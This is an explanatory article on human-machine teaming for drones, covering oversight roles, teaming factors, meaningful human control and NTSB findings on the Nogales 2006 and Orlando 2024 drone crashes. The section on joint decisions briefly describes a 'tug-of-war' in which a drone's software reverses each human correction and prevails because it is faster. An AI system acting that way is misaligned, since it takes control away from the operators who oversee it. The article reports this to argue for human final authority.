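# Human-Machine Teaming for Drones: How People and AI-Controlled Aircraft Work Together Where Safety Is at Stake

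## What human-machine teaming means for drones

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Official documents also call it an unmanned or uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV). Some drones rely entirely on a person steering from the ground, while others carry software that plots a route, detects people in video or chooses the next task. In human-machine teaming, people and a machine with some autonomy work towards a common goal by sharing information and decisions and adjusting to each other. An operator who narrows a drone's search area is directing the machine. The adjustment goes both ways if the drone's software also detects that the operator has started to respond late and cuts back its less urgent alerts.

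El Moujtahid, Gottipati and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Teaming For UAVs*, class drones as embodied AI agents, meaning software that perceives, decides and acts through a physical body. This can make a drone's errors more dangerous than a chatbot's, because a drone that malfunctions or misses a hazard can damage property or injure someone before anyone has time to react. El Moujtahid and colleagues also warn that the algorithms behind a drone's decisions may take no account of ethics or law. For example, a drone might choose the shortest route even if it crosses a crowded beach. Switching the machine off, the usual last resort with software, is also dangerous in flight because a multirotor drone falls without power.

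### Three jobs for people

El Moujtahid and colleagues describe three roles that people can have in relation to such a machine. An overseer monitors drones, judges risk and legal questions, and can stop or override them. For example, a safety officer who sees a drone drifting towards spectators can order it to land. An operator gives drones tasks, guidance or commands during a mission, such as marking a stretch of riverbank on a map for a drone to search. Operators usually work from a ground control station (the computers, displays and radio links used to direct drones from the ground). A field teammate does physical work in the same place and on the same task as the drone, like a rescuer in a boat who heads for the swimmer that the drone's camera has found.

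The jobs can overlap. In a small rescue team, one person may both assign the search area and hold the stop button, and the wish to finish the search then conflicts with the duty to end it when it becomes unsafe. The rescuer in the boat often knows the most about the scene but has the least attention to spare for a screen.

El Moujtahid and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can properly design, train, validate or operate such an agent in isolation from the larger system around it, and that the humans belong in that system from the beginning. Automating one subtask redistributes the rest and creates new dependencies, according to research cited in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). For example, a drone that searches by itself frees the operator from steering, but the operator must now check its sightings. Perfecting the aircraft, testing it alone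 and then writing a manual for whoever will work with it assumes that a function can move from a person to a machine without changing anyone else's work, an assumption known as the "substitution myth".

The argument is plausible, but El Moujtahid and colleagues assume their conclusion. Their paper presents a drone experimentation platform built on Cogment, their existing software for training AI agents alongside people. The experiments they summarise measure how well a trained drone performs and test whether demonstrations speed up its learning. None compares a drone developed together with its human teammates against one developed alone, so evidence for the argument has to come from elsewhere.

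### One decision over a river

In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) use an example from Drone Response, their system of rescue drones, to distinguish three ways of sharing a decision. A drone has found a person in a river and could drop the flotation device it carries. However, a boat crew is about to reach the swimmer, and dropping the device at that moment could hinder the rescue or put somebody at risk.

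In a human-in-the-loop arrangement the machine waits for a human decision at set points. A person dispatches the drone, and when the camera finds the swimmer the software asks whether to drop. Nothing falls until someone answers. That protects the crew, provided the person answering knows about the boat. It does nothing for the swimmer if the radio link fails or the operator is busy with another drone. (In machine learning the same phrase also covers training that uses human input.)

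In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the drone may start the drop by itself while a human watches and can cancel. This is faster than waiting for approval, but the device now falls unless the operator cancels in time, so an operator who looks up five seconds late has in effect approved the drop.

In teaming, people can still intervene, but before that point they and the drone work from a shared understanding of the mission, weigh the options against its goals and reach a joint decision. To do this, the drone's software would need the boat's position and speed, and the crew or the operator would need to see the planned drop early enough to comment on it. If the crew reports that they are ten seconds away, the drone holds the device and keeps its camera on the swimmer. If the boat's engine then stalls, dropping the device makes sense again.

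"Joint decision" doesn't specify whether the human or the machine prevails when they disagree. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a "tug-of-war" in which a human repeatedly corrects the machine and the software reverses each correction. The machine is likely to win because it is faster. Their simple remedy is to limit the drone's autonomy until the human restores it. Teaming in their sense therefore gives the human final authority and does not make the two equal.

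Two of the three arrangements fit fairly well on a ten-level scale of automation that engineers have long used, which goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 study of undersea robots. The drone that waits matches level 5, where the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and the drone with a cancellable drop matches level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto. Teaming doesn't fit any level. Johnson and colleagues object that the scale concentrates on how independent the machine is and neglects what each party needs from the other, such as the reasoning behind a proposed action, the confidence in it, or notice that conditions have changed. On the river, the decisive fact is the boat's arrival time, and no level specifies who must report it to whom.

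Researchers also disagree about what "teaming" means. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) rates teaming as high in collaboration and human involvement but only low to medium in machine autonomy, and uses a separate term, human-autonomy teaming, for work with highly autonomous agents. Cleland-Huang and colleagues, however, expect the machine in a team to be fully capable of acting alone. The drone in a study of "teaming" may therefore be unable to finish the job by itself.

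### Eight teaming factors

Making a joint decision in the few seconds available puts demands on both the people and the machine. In guidance for people who build and buy military systems, Patricia McDermott and colleagues proposed eight factors that such teamwork depends on. Cleland-Huang and colleagues adopted all eight and broadened them to include information flowing from the people to the machine. The right-hand column below applies their definitions to the river.

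| Factor | Meaning | Over the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observability | The drone's progress and the people's actions are visible | The crew can see that the drone has found the swimmer; the drone's software has the boat's position |
| Predictability | Future intentions, states and activities are transparent | The screen shows a drop twenty seconds ahead |
| Directing attention | Warnings, recommendations and indicators keep people aware of critical problems | An alert marks the boat inside the drop area |
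| Solution exploration | Both partners can draw on several views, bodies of knowledge and candidate solutions | The operator compares dropping now, dropping upstream and only filming |
| Adaptability | The team can change what it does when events take an unexpected turn | The boat's engine stalls and the drop is back on the table |
| Directability | People can redirect the drone's resources, activities and priorities | The operator sends the drone to look for a second swimmer |
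| Calibrated trust | Indicators show how far the machine's decisions deserve trust in the present context | A low score warns that glare may have fooled the camera |
| Common ground | People and machine share beliefs, assumptions and intentions | Crew and software both treat a pick-up by boat as the first choice |

Some of these eight work against each other, so a designer can't just maximise them all. Too many warnings, for example, scatter the attention they are meant to direct. Adaptability can also reduce predictability. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) noticed in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* that the more a system adjusts itself to its operator, the less sure the operator can be of what it will do, and the less willing to adapt in return.

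### Situation awareness, trust and workload

Several of the factors are meant to support situation awareness, which the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator may see the boat's symbol on the map and understand that the boat is heading for the swimmer, but fail to anticipate that it will arrive before the flotation device lands. That failure alone is enough to make a sensible-looking drop hazardous. Delay makes the problem worse. Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out that people need time to take in a display and decide, and that a static snapshot of a drone mission goes out of date within seconds or less. The operator may therefore base a careful decision on outdated information.

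Calibrated trust means that a person relies on the machine as much as its reliability in the present situation justifies, although the table lists it as something for the drone to display. Suppose a camera system finds swimmers well on calm water and badly in glare. An operator who accepts every sighting relies on it too much on a bright afternoon, while one who rechecks every sighting wastes time on a calm, grey morning. An average accuracy figure would not help either operator judge when to recheck.

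Workload is the mental, physical and time demand that a task places on a person. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at the US space agency in the 1980s. After a task, participants rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed (with poor performance counting as higher load). Each rating becomes a number from 0 to 100. In the full version participants also go through all fifteen possible pairs of the six and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their load. The number of times they pick an item becomes its weight *w*, and with *r* for the rating the total is

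(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Many studies skip the pairs and take the plain average. Either way, the score measures how demanding the task felt, not whether the person noticed the boat. A low score can come from a well-designed display or from an operator who has stopped watching, which is a reason to read it alongside a measure of situation awareness.

### Meaningful human control

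A joint decision can still go wrong, and someone must then answer for it. But if a machine does something that no person chose or foresaw, responsibility may fall on nobody. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and it first became pressing in debates about autonomous weapons. The proposed solution is meaningful human control. According to *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), the core idea of this approach is that humans should remain in control of systems that combine people and AI, and so remain morally responsible for what those systems do.

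Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, which tracks only temperature because its mercury moves with temperature and not with humidity. A rescue drone that cancels a drop when the device could hit the crew tracks the crew's safety. A drone tuned purely for fast delivery does not, however closely someone watches it. Under the tracing condition, the system's behaviour and effects must be traceable to the proper technical and moral understanding of at least one person who designs or interacts with it.

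Manual control is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. A drone could require human approval for every drop and still fail the tracing condition if nobody involved understood what its camera system tends to misidentify as a swimmer.

The two conditions are too abstract for an engineer to build much from, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues added four properties. One is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Makers of automated cars already specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic that the automation can handle. The moral version adds where the system ought to operate. A drone may be able to fly low past bedroom windows, for example, but the specification also has to cover whether it should. Geofencing, which keeps an aircraft inside set boundaries, and route planning that weighs the risk to people below can enforce some of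 these limits. The researchers acknowledge that the moral boundary remains blurred, and people have to judge when to depart from it or when not to use the AI at all.

People and AI must also have compatible representations of the task, the context and each other's abilities. Without them, a driver may believe that a car's automation has control while the automation operates as if the driver has it. The same error can occur with drones at every takeover, when control passes from software to a person or back.

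The next property is the most useful for judging accidents. It orders three quantities for each person:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. An overseer with a stop button has authority, but if the warning comes two seconds before impact, she probably lacks the ability to act in time. By this rule, the design was then wrong to make her responsible. The concept often comes with a promise of clear accountability, which *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues is achieved when people can prove that they met reasonable duties of control at the critical stage. That works only if they were able to meet those duties. Otherwise the human is there to take the blame, a role that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expressly reject.

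Finally, the AI's actions and human decisions should be explicitly linked in both directions. Anyone making a morally weighty choice about the system should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and an investigator should afterwards be able to trace an outcome back to the choices behind it. In practice, this means logging designers' and managers' decisions as well as commands from the control station.

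El Moujtahid and colleagues present the four properties as repairs to a definition they consider inconsistent, because people may lack the expertise to control an AI system. That seems a little unfair to the original definition, since its tracing condition already requires someone who understands the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say their own aim was to close a gap between philosophy and engineering practice. They developed the properties through structured discussion among specialists from several fields and illustrated them with automated cars and AI-based hiring. They did not test whether the properties make a drone safer.

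### Teammate or tool

Some people object to calling this a "team". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, traces the disagreement to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider hoped for a symbiosis of people and computers, which the review interprets as a two-way partnership. Douglas Engelbart wanted to augment human intellect with tools that extend a person's abilities and stay under that person's control.

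In 2007 Groom and Nass, who studied how people interact with robots, compared robots with the requirements for a successful teammate identified in research on human teams. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them from the team. The argument is persuasive in river rescue. A rescuer going into cold water relies on a colleague in the boat partly because the colleague understands what drowning is and would be ashamed to let it happen. A drone has no equivalent of that understanding or shame. Groom and Nass suggested other structures for groups of people and robots rather than keeping the two apart.

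The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the teammate metaphor on design grounds. He prefers the term "supertools" or, as SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* reports, "tele-bots" under human control. The article also reports the complaint that the metaphor encourages designers to imitate human abilities when they could exploit what computers do distinctively. For example, a drone can hover over one spot for minutes with a thermal camera, and designers have no human equivalent to imitate. In the same article, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan lists three problems that often follow when people treat humanlike robots as peers: misuse out of emotional attachment, false expectations that the robot will take responsibility, and mistaken beliefs about its purpose. The false expectation of responsibility is the dangerous one here, because if every crew member assumes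 the drone is looking after a swimmer, no one takes responsibility for the swimmer.

Research practice gives the critics some support. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experimental studies from 53 papers on human-AI teams. In the largest group, of 18 studies, a person and an AI took turns on a task, typically with the AI recommending and the person deciding. Hughes and Habli found it hard to explain how that AI was more than a tool. A strict definition, which requires the AI to have unique capabilities and people to perceive it as a teammate, would exclude 25 of the 54 studies (46%). Their search covered only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it could have missed work under labels such as human-autonomy teaming. The count shows that researchers use the word "team" loosely, but it doesn't rule out a machine being a teammate.

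The defenders mean something more modest by the word than the critics suppose. Klein and colleagues wrote three years before Groom and Nass, but their paper works as a reply. They set four requirements for joint activity: participants agree to work together, can predict one another, can direct one another and maintain common ground. The agreement, which they call a Basic Compact, obliges anyone who is dropping out to signal it. They say that no existing or foreseeable automation can enter fully into such a compact as people do. At most, they imagine an agent joining a team as a young child or a novice might. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduce what is needed to observability and directability.

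Read this way, "team player" is a specification, and an example from Klein and colleagues shows why one might want it. Ice forms on an aircraft's wing, and the automation compensates for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. The crew learns of the problem only when the automation nears the limit of what it can do, and then takes over late and unprepared. The automation worked as a tool right up to that limit, but a reasonably good colleague would have mentioned the growing trouble. Designers can make automation do the same without a theory of machine selfhood.

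Coactive design, an approach from Johnson and colleagues, is organised around interdependence. This includes "soft" interdependence, which a task does not strictly need, such as a progress report or a warning about something unexpected. Johnson and colleagues doubt that a completely capable person with no skill at working with others would fit into most everyday situations. They say drone development began with stable flight and route-following, moved on to how much people would let the aircraft do by itself, and now has to deal with how several drones and their operators can work as a team.

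*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) goes further than these defenders. Drawing on the bond between handlers and war dogs, it argues that people should view military AI systems as teammates, though it does not claim that they really are agents. It reasons that treating an opaque and sometimes unpredictable system as a simple tool like a hammer is risky. That concern is fair, but the proposal recommends something close to the attitude that Robert warns about, and users could learn to be wary of an opaque machine without learning to regard it as a comrade.

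Neither side regards a drone as a person, and a supertool, like a team player, would need to be observable and directable. They disagree about initiative. Klein and colleagues also want an agent that models its partners' intentions, interprets their signals and helps negotiate goals. In the river rescue, an excellent tool would show the swimmer, the boat and the drop area, then wait for a command. A team player would infer from the boat's course that the crew intends to make the pick-up, and propose holding back the device. Rescuers might do better with the drone that makes proposals, or they might come to rely on it and stop watching the water. Trials with rescuers, rather than argument over the word, could settle this.

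## Two accidents involving operators and their drones: Nogales 2006 and Orlando 2024

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the drone crashes near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 and in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024. None of these drones was a learning AI agent, and all were much simpler than a drone that proposes a plan to its crew. The Nogales aircraft flew on autopilot under a pilot's control, with a stored route for emergencies, and the Orlando drones followed paths that people had prepared in advance. Both systems mostly followed their settings, but the people in charge didn't know the settings were wrong. The same problem applies to drones with learned behaviour, which also depend on settings and whose operators have more to keep track of.

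### Nogales: one lever with two functions

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the Nogales aircraft, a Predator B with a wingspan of 66 feet (20 metres). Its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it under contract from a ground control station at an army airfield in Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the station had two nearly identical consoles. Normally a pilot flew the aircraft from the first while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could fly from the second.

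Each console had a "condition lever", and its effect depended on what the console was controlling.

| Lever position | When the console flies the aircraft | When the console works the camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | Fuel valve open, engine can run | Iris opens wider |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Iris stays locked |
| Back | Engine off, propeller blades turn edge-on to the air | Iris narrows |

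Camera operators typically left the lever in the middle, a position that would shut down the engine when someone next flew the aircraft from that seat.

Before take-off, a technician could not establish a radio link from the first console. On advice from the manufacturer's support staff, he swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles. The link then worked, and the aircraft left almost two hours late. A log in the station listed 16 "lockups", or frozen screens, since the previous December, but it contained no data that could explain them.

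The pilot began his second stint of the night at 3 a.m. Soon afterwards the lower screen on his console went blank, then came back with frozen data. He told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the second console, and the agent left the station. The checklist for switching consoles required the pilot to match the new console's controls to the old one's. It also called for pilots in both seats, ready to switch back, and under CBP's procedures the technician should have acted as co-pilot. None of this happened, and the pilot later told investigators that he had been in a "hurry".

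The station's recordings show what followed.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears; the nose pitches up, then down |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft enters a left turn |
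| 03:35:03 | The station loses all data and video |

The engine-out warning appeared on the screen four seconds after the switch. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the satellite link had dropped out. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why.

He had about two minutes before the data stopped. Pushing the lever forward was the first step towards restarting the engine, but it might not have been enough. Without engine power, the aircraft was running on its battery and had shut down some equipment to save electricity, including the satellite link that the automatic ignition needed to work.

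Instead, the two men cut the station's radio link to the aircraft. The pilot described this as his decision, but the technician recalled telling him to do it after the pilot said that the second console had frozen as well. Cutting the link was supposed to start the lost-link procedure, in which the aircraft climbs and flies a stored route until contact returns. That would have been reasonable if only the console had failed. But without engine power the Predator could only descend, and it soon dropped below the station's line of sight, out of radio contact. The pilot's former instructor arrived from a nearby hangar and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions, but by then nobody could correct them from the ground.

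Air traffic controllers also lacked accurate information about the flight. The battery-saving measures had switched off the transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to radar. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the NTSB found that the controllers expected the drone to return to its base, as it had after earlier lost links. CBP had changed the stored route without telling them. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency. The aircraft hit the ground at about 3:50 a.m., within 100 yards of a house, and injured nobody. The manager of the control centre later said he hadn't considered it an aircraft accident, because nobody had been on board.

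The pilot erred by switching consoles without the checklist or a second pilot, but the design made the consequences far worse than they had to be. Nothing in the system blocked a transfer that would stop the engine, the alarm did not identify the fault, and the loss of the engine disabled equipment that might have helped to restart it. Of the eight teaming factors, observability and directing attention failed first, because the lever's new function and the warning were both easy to miss. Common ground failed between the pilot and the machine, because the pilot did not know he had shut off the fuel, while the machine had registered the lever's position as a command to stop. Common ground and predictability also failed between the control station and air traffic control.

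The pilot's training had done little to prepare him for this. He had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console had no lever that needed matching, and only 27 on the Predator B. His records showed that he had not completed the training module on handing over control in flight. CBP had verbally approved him to fly, provided an instructor was in the control station with him.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the instructor's absence. It said that the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's inadequate supervision of the programme contributed to the accident. *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) sets out the board's 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and five to the FAA. In the first, the board asked CBP to have General Atomics modify the system so that nobody could shut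 the engine down inadvertently. In the second, it asked for distinct warnings in order of urgency. By a rough count, six of the 17 concern changes to the aircraft or its control station, including a way to restart the engine after a lost link, and only two concern pilot training. The board also asked for a backup pilot and for stored routes that reduce the danger to people below.

### Orlando: a show in the wrong place

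The Orlando accident also involved an operator starting a flight with wrong settings. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements had set out 500 small drones in a grid on a peninsula in Lake Eola, in the city centre. Each weighed about one kilogram and had four propellers. ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida* reported a crowd of thousands.

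The position of such a show depends on a centre point and a heading (the direction in which the whole formation faces), which the crew enters into the software. If the centre does not lie over the physical grid, the software's map of where each drone is standing no longer matches the ground. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a news story on the board's report of September 2026, lists what was wrong that night:

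- The centre point was about 5 metres from its intended location, and as a result the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths.
- The heading was off by about 7 degrees, which moved the show's flight position about 18 metres closer to the spectators.
- When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update, and two kept a different position.
- The geofence, the boundary meant to contain the drones, had a buffer of 5 metres. The company had cut its standard buffer to 1 metre twelve days earlier, but the pilot had not updated the laptop.

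Seven degrees sounds harmless. But a rotation moves each point in proportion to its distance from the pivot, by roughly

distance × 7 × π / 180 ≈ 0.12 × distance.

If the rotation alone caused the 18-metre shift, the shifted point was about 150 metres from the pivot. The same rotation would be much harder to see close to the launch grid, where a crew would naturally look.

The geofence should have limited the damage, but according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the wrong heading had also brought the fence too close to the audience. The outdated buffer reduced the safety area further. A fence set separately, from the actual edge of the crowd, could have caught the heading error because it would not have turned with the show.

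In the last minutes before the show, the crew was dealing with a different problem, about five drones that would not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before showtime. They then restarted the whole fleet, which brought all but two drones to a green "show ready" status. The crew removed those two, armed the rest and began the countdown.

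The drones should have risen in even layers at lift-off but did not. As they moved towards their first picture, some shifted position and height and collided. Drones fell, and one sped towards the audience. A drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). The NTSB listed a total of 48 drones as recovered or lost in the lake, about a tenth of the fleet.

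Early accounts emphasised a missing file. The preliminary report noted that the launch parameter file, which held the final flight paths, had never been sent to the drones. In its 2026 findings, the board determined that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. It also criticised Sky Elements for having no formal process for a second person to verify critical settings. The two explanations are compatible, and both show that a green status did not mean that the right show was ready to fly in the right place.

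### What the crew could have stopped

The best chance to catch the errors was before the countdown, when fixing them would only have delayed the show. A colleague comparing the centre on the screen with the grid on the ground might have found a 5-metre error, and a list of the settings on each drone would have shown the two that differed. But the preliminary report describes a crew fixing connections five minutes before showtime, and Sky Elements later proposed more time on site to reduce the pressure.

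The uneven layers were the first visible sign of trouble after takeoff. The preliminary report does not give the time between that sign and the first collision, so it is not possible to tell from it whether an alert pilot could have intervened. A drone that loses all lift at 50 metres, for example, reaches the ground in a little over three seconds. After a collision, no operator would have had time to pick out the falling drone, work out where it would land and warn the people underneath.

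The pilot had to decide whether to pause the drones still in the air. He watched them directly and on the ground control station, and let the show run to its end. He told the NTSB that pausing took several steps and that continuing was safest for the audience, given the flight paths and the need to recover drones in mid-air. The remaining drones landed without further incident. Nobody knows whether pausing would have been worse, but his reasoning was sensible, because stopping hundreds of drones in flight can create new collisions.

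The human errors were therefore mostly errors of preparation, and neither the design nor the company's procedures caught them. The software accepted a centre that did not match the grid and updates that reached only part of the fleet, and the procedures did not require a second person to check. Of the teaming factors, the crew lacked observability before lift-off, had little directability after it, and lacked common ground with the drones about where the show was.

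The FAA acted against both the company and the pilot. DroneXL (2025) reported that the agency had suspended Sky Elements' waiver for its drone shows, and that cancellations followed across the country. The FAA (2026) later listed a licence suspension for "multiple safety violations" at the Lake Eola show among its enforcement actions against remote pilots. Sky Elements is flying again under a new *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization*, which the FAA issued in 2026.

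### The moral crumple zone

Both probable causes begin with something a pilot failed to do. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what she sees as a common pattern in accidents with automated systems, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

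*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics literature, applies the idea to teams of human operators and drone swarms in disaster response. It distinguishes three levels: the operator's interface, the organisation around it, and the laws and public ideas that define a crisis and justify intervention. Longo argues that many of the hardest problems arise where these levels meet. For example, a legal demand for human oversight may become an organisation's procedure and finally a box on a screen that the operator has to confirm. The operator is then formally responsible but has no practical chance to object. Longo also warns that early interface choices can become fixed in procedures and training for years.

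Longo uses four requirements from Sterz and colleagues to judge whether a human supervisor really oversees a system: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. An operator without them is likely to end up in the crumple zone. Longo's review surveys arguments, reports no new experiments and describes its design proposals as working hypotheses. The two accidents provide a modest test of these ideas.

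Before the switch at Nogales, the pilot could have kept the engine running by moving one lever, and the knowledge he needed was in the checklist. After the switch he still had the lever but no longer understood what was wrong. In Orlando the pilot could have delayed the launch and checked the centre and heading. After the first collisions he knew something had gone badly wrong but could do almost nothing for the people below. In both cases the pilot met the requirements much better before the critical moment than after it. The crumple-zone charge would therefore be strongest if investigators had blamed the pilots for failing to rescue the situation, but the NTSB's probable causes cite their preparation instead.

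Besides the pilots, the board criticised the manufacturer and CBP in the Nogales case and the company's lack of a cross-check in the Orlando case. Its chairman described the Nogales findings as "a wide range of safety issues" in the NTSB's announcement (2007). Neither investigation fits the strong version of Elish's idea, in which the operator takes all the blame.

A weaker version does fit. The statement of probable cause for Nogales does not mention the shared lever, although the first recommendation is to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns. Anyone who reads only the statement learns that a pilot skipped a checklist, but not that an ordinary camera setting could stop an engine. In another accident, in August 2006, a contractor at a Nevada air base tried to retract a Predator's landing gear, pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine. The U.S. Air Force's summary, *Predator accident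 report released*, attributes the crash to "pilot error", which is accurate but does not explain why a pilot reaching for the landing gear could so easily stop the engine.

Better evidence of what people knew at the time would help prevent unfair blame. Longo recommends that logs record the reasons available to operators as well as the outcomes, and that reviews distinguish overload or lack of competence from culpable rule-breaking and from reasonable disagreement about the rules. Investigators at Nogales had no recording of the conversations inside the control station, which is partly why the pilot's and technician's accounts remain hard to reconcile. The NTSB asked for such conversations to be recorded in future.

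More recording can also hurt operators. Some researchers want drone systems to estimate an operator's mental state from brain activity, heart rate or eye movements, and to take over tasks when the person seems overloaded. Longo warns that an employer could later use fatigue data to rank or discipline operators. If operators are monitored this way but can't tell how the machine works, they could be easier to blame than the Nogales pilot was.

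### The case for holding operators responsible

The crumple zone concept can also lead us to excuse too much. By the technician's account, the Nogales pilot was on the phone asking for help before he switched consoles. If so, he had time to read a five-item checklist, including the third item, which covered the lever that stopped the engine. The autopilot was holding height, speed and heading. He was an experienced pilot and a certified flight instructor, and he knew that a checklist existed. The lever's poor placement made it so dangerous not to follow the checklist, but it does not explain why he didn't follow it.

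The Orlando pilot was in a similar position. Placing a show correctly is a central part of the job, and he did this work on the ground, where he could have asked for more time. The spectators could not check the settings and had to rely on him. The FAA makes a related argument about deterrence. It holds drone operators responsible for knowing and following the rules, and its chief counsel promised to hold them "fully accountable" for violations. Operators who could always point to a flaw in the software would have less reason to look for one before take-off. However, the FAA offers no evidence that suspending licences reduces accidents of this kind.

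The rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, or authority exceed ability, helps to divide the blame. It supports holding both pilots responsible for checks they could have made. But it supports blaming the Nogales pilot less than the checklist alone suggests, because his training on the handover was incomplete and other people let him fly without an instructor in the room. CBP and General Atomics had months to act and a log that showed many lockups. Sky Elements could have required a second check at any show. These organisations were better able to prevent the accidents than either pilot was in the last few minutes, so they should bear more of the responsibility.

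WDBO reported that after the Orlando accident, Sky Elements added setup time, expanded its training and began to require a chief pilot or second-in-command to verify the settings before launch. These changes are useful, but they all depend on people being careful. Software that blocked the launch when the show's centre did not match the positions of the drones on the ground would protect the audience even if two people had both missed the error.

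## Designing rescue drones to work with emergency crews

At Nogales and Orlando, the machines had no information about what their operators believed, so they could not warn them that those beliefs were wrong. Drone Response, the rescue system from the river example, is an attempt to reduce this problem. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame built it for missions in which several drones search, keep watch and deliver equipment alongside emergency crews, and they want its software to track the people as well as the aircraft.

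Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe three main parts. Each drone carries an "Onboard Pilot", a program that runs above the autopilot and selects the drone's next task. The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable and flies it to a given point. The Onboard Pilot selects tasks using a state machine, which is a set of possible tasks and the events that move the drone from one to another. For example, a drone switches from "searching" to "victim detected" when its camera detects a person. Messages from other drones or from the ground can also trigger a switch.

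The ground control station consists of many small programs, each with one job. One leases blocks of airspace to the drones so that no two fly in the same block, another coordinates the drones' tasks, and another checks mission plans for safety. The third part is the interfaces. People mostly work through maps, video and buttons on a screen, but they can also fly a drone directly with a hand-held radio controller in an emergency or for a task the software has not yet learned.

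Firefighters took part in the design, a process Ankit Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and others described in 2020. The researchers gave emergency workers cards explaining common ways a display can damage situation awareness, such as information overload, so that people with no training in interface design could criticise a proposed screen in specific terms. Cleland-Huang and colleagues recommend that designers of such systems ask detailed questions rather than general ones. To learn what predictability requires, for instance, designers should ask how reliable each automated task is in different conditions and what kinds of change would make the drone alter its plan.

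### The MAPE-K loop

Drone Response runs on a control loop that Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM described in 2003 for computer systems that manage themselves. Engineers call it MAPE-K, after its four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) and the knowledge that the steps share. Suppose that a drone is searching a river when mist comes in:

1. Monitor: the drone collects camera images, its position and its battery level.
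2. Analyse: the software detects that the camera can no longer pick out a person from the present height.
3. Plan: the software selects a descent of 8 metres.
4. Execute: the autopilot flies the drone down, and the loop begins again.

The shared knowledge includes the map, the mission's goals and "runtime models", which are descriptions of the system that the software updates during the flight. One such model might record each drone's current task. In Drone Response, each drone runs the loop for its own tasks, and the ground station runs it for the whole mission.

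The loop can run without a person, and Cleland-Huang and colleagues observe that the main goal of any such control system is to take humans out of the loop. They cite a review of runtime models that found hardly any included human factors such as situation awareness. Their extension keeps the four steps and accounts for people in each.

### Adding people to each step

In the monitoring step, the machine also collects data about the humans' goals, instructions, workload and response times. Most of this comes from clicks on the screen and movements of the radio controller, although Cleland-Huang and colleagues mention that it could also come from microphones, eye trackers and brain interfaces. On the river, the operator might enter that the missing person is wearing a red sweater and that a witness saw them near a particular bend. The first fact goes to the software that examines the video,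 and the second goes to the route planner. The system can also record how long the operator took to answer its last request.

For the analysis step, Cleland-Huang and colleagues call for live views that show the drone's present position, what it did earlier and why, and what it plans to do next. People also analyse the scene without a screen. A rescuer on the bank who sees a drone drifting towards a tree can grab the radio controller and interrupt the loop.

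People and drones share the planning. A person can change the mission's goals, redraw a route or take over a task that the drone is doing badly. The drone plans changes to its flight and to how it communicates. If the operator starts responding more slowly, the drone can change the type of alerts it sends or send them less often.

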